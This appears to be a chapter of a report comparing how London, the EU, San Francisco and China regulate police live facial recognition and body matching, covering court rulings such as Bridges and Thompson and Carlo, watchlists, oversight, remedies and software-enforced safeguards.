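Operators cannot ask 50,000 passers-by for consent to compare their faces, so the law has to specify who authorises a deployment, who may be on the watchlist, where and when the cameras may run, how accurate the system must be, how long operators may keep data, who inspects the operators, and what remedies a wronged person has.

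The table compares the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy, the EU's 2024 AI Act as it applies to live police use, San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, and the measures China's internet regulator and police ministry brought into force in June 2025.

| Question | London | European Union | San Francisco | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises? | A senior officer in the force | A court or independent authority | Nobody: city departments may not use it | No approval for each use; large operators register |
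| Who may be listed? | Suspects, people wanted by courts or under certain orders, missing people | Suspects in listed serious crimes, certain victims, missing people, people posing grave threats | Nobody | No set categories |
| Where and when? | Hotspots, events and key sites, or on specific intelligence | Where strictly necessary for a permitted purpose | Nowhere | Public places, if public security requires it, with signs |
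| What accuracy? | No legal figure | "Appropriate", with no figure | Not applicable | No figure |
| How long is data kept? | Unmatched templates: immediate deletion | Data protection law applies; deletion if a court refuses approval | Not applicable | Shortest time necessary |
| Who inspects? | The force's own board and several outside bodies | Market and data protection authorities | The city's elected board | Internet regulator and police |
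| What remedy? | Court claim or complaint to the data regulator | Complaint to an authority or court claim | Lawsuit to stop a breach | Complaint to the authorities |

The Met's column summarises a policy that the force wrote and can change, whereas the other three summarise legislation. Britain has no statute specifically on live facial recognition. Police rely on their general common-law powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law, so the courts have had to work out what those limits require.

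### What British judges have decided

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court for using face matching in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could include almost anyone.

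The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The court did not accept the supplier's wish to keep its training data secret as an excuse.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. Police could continue scanning once they had written clearer rules and checked their software.

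In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) had to decide whether the Met's rules were now clear enough. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch brought the case. Officers had stopped Thompson after the software matched him to his brother. The claimants accepted that police may use the technology in principle, but argued that the policy gave officers so much freedom that its scope depended on their wishes instead of on law. This is a question of foreseeability, separate from whether a deployment is proportionate, which the claimants chose not to raise.

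The High Court rejected the claimants' challenge to the police policy. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy's limits on why, where and against whom officers may use the cameras together prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had objected that "operational experience" could help to define a crime hotspot. The judges took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not an individual officer's hunch.

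William Page notes on the legal blog Inforrm that the ruling left several questions open. The court did not decide whether the Met's use was necessary, and the claimants barely argued discrimination. The court accepted that the force might have used one watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a question of practice rather than policy. It called a possible extension to permanent cameras speculative, although Croydon already had them. The judges also refused to admit Carlo's account of officers stopping people who had covered their faces, again because it concerned practice. Someone could therefore still challenge a particular deployment as disproportionate or discriminatory.

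Big Brother Watch responded that Thompson was seeking to appeal and started raising money for it.

### Who authorises a deployment

At the Met, an officer applies to deploy the system on a standard form and attaches assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim, and the commander on the ground can stop the deployment at any time. Holgate and Farbey saw this chain of command as a protection against arbitrary decisions, although everyone in it works for the Met.

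Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places. Exceptions allow it to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them.

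The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded footage. Article 26 forbids untargeted searches but does not limit police to serious crimes, and they can apply for approval up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, which is the usual reason for a retrospective search. These rules are among the Act's high-risk provisions, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

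Police therefore have a good reason to classify a search as later rather than live. The Act treats identification as live if it happens without "significant delay", but doesn't define that delay in minutes. In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Police send pictures to a forensic institute for comparison, and civil liberties groups argued that this process was fast enough to count as live.

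Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, advises Britain not to copy the Act because its safeguards are "at best vague". That criticism is fair for the boundary between live and later searches, but less so for the approval rule for live use, which is clear about who decides and when.

In Britain, JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants independent approval before any of the riskiest uses, including live matching. Gikay (2026) would keep internal approval for most deployments and add an independent check for specified ones. The Home Office's news release of 4 November 2026 describes enforcement after a breach but not independent approval beforehand.

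The Met's log lists about 295 deployments in a little over nine months, or roughly one a day. A single judge could probably handle an application for each deployment, although approval could become a formality if every application described the same kind of hotspot.

### Who may be listed

The Met's watchlist for a crime hotspot may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders whom several agencies supervise to protect the public. Qualifying offences include terrorism, sexual violence, theft, fraud, damage to property and immigration offences. Big Brother Watch credits its legal action with removing broad categories such as victims, associates and people at "risk of harm". Victims of serious crime and vulnerable people can still go on a watchlist, but only if specific intelligence suggests they will be nearby.

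The EU's list is much narrower. It covers 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically targeting. An ordinary shoplifter could be on a London watchlist but not on one under the AI Act, which would also make a standing list of 18,000 people very hard to justify.

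The European Court of Human Rights considered the seriousness of the offence in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), which concerned the Moscow metro protester with the cardboard figure. He had failed to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that endangered nobody. The court held that using facial recognition to identify and arrest him had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and that live use required the highest level of justification. It awarded him €9,800 in damages. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so he had little prospect of collecting the money, but the court's reasoning still matters to Britain and the other countries in that system. The ruling does not settle whether police may scan a high street for people suspected of offences ranging from shoplifting to rape.

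The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opposes justifying an intrusive use that seriously harms a few people by adding up the small benefits of preventing many minor harms across the population. This position, set out in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, would make it harder to defend a list full of petty offenders. The judges in Bridges also refused to add up small effects, but those were intrusions, so the refusal helped the police. JUSTICE goes further than the ICO and would allow these technologies only against serious harm.

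One organisation's policy does not bind another, so the Met's list of offences does not restrict the administrative immigration enforcement that The Dispute Index described.

### Where and when

To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into small hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its police area. Officers may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

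The parties disagreed about how much of London the hotspots and access routes cover. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London who gave evidence for the claimants, first estimated that hotspots covered 47% of the city and access routes another 38%. After criticism that he had included rivers and back gardens, he counted only roads and got a combined 62%. The Met estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London, or 7.6% counting only places where cameras could physically go.

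The two top quarters may overlap completely or not at all, so hotspots can cover from 25% to 50% of hexagons. Both estimates of the hotspot area fall within that range. The court found the percentages irrelevant because a rule's clarity does not depend on how large an area it covers. That is right for foreseeability, but the size of the area matters a great deal for proportionality. The measure is also relative, so if crime halved everywhere in London, at least a quarter of the hexagons would still qualify.

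The Met's policy treats clinics, places of worship, schools and polling stations as sensitive but doesn't rule out using the cameras there. Officers must also consider whether cameras would deter people from attending a protest. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, wants police to meet a higher standard of justification at protests. The Met should normally give the public notice on its website, and it must place signs outside the zone of recognition so that people can read them before the cameras can match their faces.

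China's 2025 measures allow facial recognition cameras in public places only for public security. They forbid facial recognition in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms, and they require businesses to offer another way to check identity where one exists. These rules limit the police much less than companies, because the police can invoke public security themselves.

Hong Kong has no law specific to facial recognition. Its police are expanding a camera network that the government plans to increase to 60,000 cameras by 2028, and the security secretary, Chris Tang, said in 2025 that the police would naturally use AI to track suspects. The general privacy ordinance covers the expansion, but its limits on using data do not apply where they would hinder crime prevention.

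### What accuracy the law requires

None of these laws sets a maximum false alert rate. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 within a few weeks in July 2024, and no law would have stopped it from lowering the threshold instead. The FPIR limit of 1 in 1,000 described earlier is only a suggestion in national police guidance.

The Home Office plans to require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. This would turn the lesson of *Bridges* into an explicit duty, but the tests' value depends on details missing from the announcement. Given the weaknesses of the equitability test, the law or its code would need to specify the number of people in each group, the length of the list and the largest acceptable gap between groups. *Thompson and Carlo* gives no guidance on these details, because nobody challenged the Met's evidence that its software showed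 no significant differences.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges suppliers to declare what their systems achieve. It also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, countries can exempt the police from this check if they consider it disproportionate, so it could be missing in cases where a mistake can lead to an arrest. The Commission proposed postponing both the accuracy and confirmation requirements, along with other provisions.

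### How long operators keep data

The Met's system deletes unmatched templates and blurs the faces of unmatched people in the pictures officers see. China's rules allow face data to be stored only as long as necessary, but separate regulations from April 2025 require operators of public-security cameras to keep the video for at least 30 days. The video matters as much as the template because software can compute a new template from it at any time.

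Deleting data can make abuse harder to investigate. British law partly resolves this by requiring police to log what users do in automated systems. According to the ICO, the logs must cover at least collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. A log entry can show that an officer ran a search at 3.15 pm even after the faces examined in that search have been deleted.

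### Who inspects

The Home Office lists many oversight bodies in Britain, including the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners, the ICO, police and crime commissioners and the police inspectorate, and calls the result "fragmented and difficult to understand". The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* identifies a gap in this oversight, as the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales has no legal duty to oversee how police use images. Scotland has had a biometrics act since 2020 and a statutory code since 2022, although its police have not deployed live facial recognition.

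The government proposes a statutory framework for police and other public bodies. The Home Office would merge existing oversight roles into one independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would help write a binding code for the police, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate code.

The new body would need a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, whereas the ICO can already order an organisation to stop processing data without going to court. The ICO supports clearer rules but opposes putting all oversight in one body, because two regulators could give police contradictory instructions. It points out that regulators usually cannot enforce codes of practice directly and instead act on breaches of the underlying law. Parliament would therefore have to put the important limits in the statute. If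 the changes weakened data protection, the EU might stop treating British standards as adequate, which would disrupt the exchange of police data.

William Webster, the current commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed seven unanswered questions in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026):

- Which safeguards will be in the statute, and which in the code?
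- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
- Who will judge whether each application works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
- How will national technical standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the rules for businesses?
- Will the new body have enough resources?

The most important question is whether the rules are set in a statute or a code, because a minister can usually change a code more easily than Parliament can change an act. Another pressing question is whether the rules cover businesses as well as the police. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argues for consistent standards for police and private users. A shopper who is wrongly flagged has the same problem whoever owns the camera, and a shop may pass its suspicions to the police.

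The government intends to use the Police Reform Bill to regulate facial recognition, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for ministers to lay the bill before Parliament. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology, including live facial recognition. When the consultation opened in December 2025, the Home Office expected new laws to take about two years, Computer Weekly reported. Meanwhile, it has paid to triple the number of camera vans. JUSTICE had asked for a pause in the rollout until the consultation was over.

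### What a wronged person can do

Thompson's stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch, and he received a settlement after suing. Few people could do the same without a campaign group's support. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, so a person whom officers detain for that reason only has a strong complaint. But the complaint may go to the ICO, the force, a police watchdog or a court, depending on what went wrong. Gikay proposes a single place for complaints and redress.

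Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue private companies over unlawful face scans for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, without having to prove a dollar amount of harm. The act exempts government agencies. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years in response to the chain's false matches. The ban protects future customers but does not compensate the people whom staff had already confronted.

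All of these remedies require the person to know that a match took place. People whom body matching wrongly adds to someone else's route rarely know it, so inspectors would have to look for these errors without waiting for a complaint.

### City bans and their gaps

San Francisco was the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, and others, including Boston, followed. These bans apply only to the organisations and technologies they name, so San Francisco's does not bind federal agencies or private companies. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

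Police can also get results from other agencies or private camera networks. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches despite the city's ban, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. A ban on using the technology therefore also needs to cover requesting searches and receiving results.

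Body matching is a more fundamental gap in bans on face matching. San Francisco's ban covers identifying people by their faces, so a tool that tracks them by a coat and a rucksack falls outside it. The city also requires approval for surveillance technology in general, but in 2024 voters allowed police to try new tools for a year before approval. Veritone's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that the company's tool, Track, was designed to help where police may not track faces. Federal prosecutors began using Track in 2024. The customer total does not show how many police departments use it where face matching is banned.

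### Is a coat biometric data?

EU police data law and Britain's Data Protection Act define biometric data in almost the same way. Under both, the data must come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

The body embedding of the woman in the green coat clearly comes from technical processing. It is less clear whether the embedding relates to her physical characteristics, because it mixes her build with her coat, which is not a physical characteristic, and the two are hard to separate. Unique identification is the biggest obstacle, since another woman in a similar coat may get almost the same embedding.

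Nguyen and colleagues conclude that body matching probably does not count as biometric identification. They argue that if it did, any AI search for pictures of a person would count too, and biometric data would be harder to distinguish from ordinary personal data. But their remarks on the AI Act refer to the 2021 proposal, whose definition of biometric data required unique identification. The final Act dropped that condition, and its preamble lists body shape, gait and posture among the features a system can recognise. A gait template is therefore more likely to be biometric data under the AI Act than under police data law.

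A track may identify someone in law even if it has no name attached. In 2019, the lower court in the Bridges case held that a passer-by's face template was personal data because it singled him out from everyone else, even if the police did not know who he was. The same reasoning fits a record of someone's route through a station. The ICO also considers it personal data processing when police match clothing or belongings to identify particular people or make decisions about them. The AI Act's ban is narrower. It covers systems that establish identity by comparing biometric data with a reference database, and the Act does not make clear whether recognising someone as "the same woman as at the entrance" counts as establishing her identity.

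| What the police search for | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Remote biometric identification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green coats, to find one woman | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Her whole-body embedding | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Her gait or body shape | Yes | Probably, under the AI Act | Unclear if nobody links it to a name |
| Her face, on a watchlist, with her body used to extend the route | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for the face match |

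If a definition depends on unique identification, a system that distinguishes people less reliably is less likely to count as biometric, even though it attributes more routes to the wrong person. JUSTICE avoids this problem by defining the technology by its purpose, so its proposed law would cover any tool that police use to identify, match, monitor or profile people. The Home Office's phrase "similar technologies" leaves room for that approach, but the bill will have to specify whether clothing is included.

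The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers covert tracking. Police who plan to use street cameras to follow a particular person secretly may need authorisation under the act, even if the cameras are in plain view. The act applies less clearly to later searches of footage recorded for general purposes.

Body matching has no watchlist to restrict, so rules for it must specify who may run a search, for which offences and how far back it may go. Approval to search the hour around a robbery would be quite different from approval to trace someone's movements over a month.

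### Limits that engineers can enforce

Some rules can be built into the software, so that compliance does not depend on each officer's memory. The simplest is a minimum match threshold. The program will not start if the threshold is set below an approved value, which only someone outside the operational team can change. That value must be set separately for each version of each product.

A cap on the watchlist can follow from a limit on false alerts. In the Met's 2023 test, at a threshold of 0.6, a list of 10,000 images produced a false match for one in 6,000 passers-by, or about one per 60 million comparisons. The longest acceptable list is then:

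maximum list length = highest acceptable FPIR ÷ chance of a false match per comparison

| Limit on false alerts | Longest list at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 passers-by | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 passers-by | 6,000 |
| One per deployment of 16,000 faces | 3,750 |

Between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met's lists held between 13,419 and 19,199 entries. The limit in national guidance would let them triple in length, while the two stricter limits would force the Met to shorten them or keep a higher threshold. These caps are probably cautious, because from January to early September 2024 the Met recorded one false alert per 33,435 faces, mostly at a threshold of 0.6. That is a much lower rate than the test would predict for lists of that length. A regulator could start from the test result and relax the cap if results from street use justified it.

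The software can hold a face's template only in temporary memory and, if it matches nobody, overwrite it as soon as the comparison ends. Watchlists can carry an expiry time after which the program will not load them. Body matching is harder to limit, because deleting the embeddings achieves little if the operator keeps the video. To restrict searches to the past 24 hours, the system has to delete both once they are 24 hours old. A buyer of a tool meant only to find objects could require it to leave people out of its searchable index, and test this with pictures of bags and clothing as well as whole people.

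Logs are only useful as evidence if the force cannot edit them without detection. One solution is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes or removes an entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. The force would also have to send the latest fingerprint to the regulator regularly, since otherwise it could edit an entry and recompute all the fingerprints that follow.

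The published version of the log should include the threshold, the length and make-up of the list, and the numbers of faces scanned, alerts, unconfirmed matches and stops of the wrong person. It should list stops separately because not every false alert leads to one. According to the Met's court evidence, four of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025 led to no contact with the person. The log should also record the share of volunteers the system misses in regular tests.
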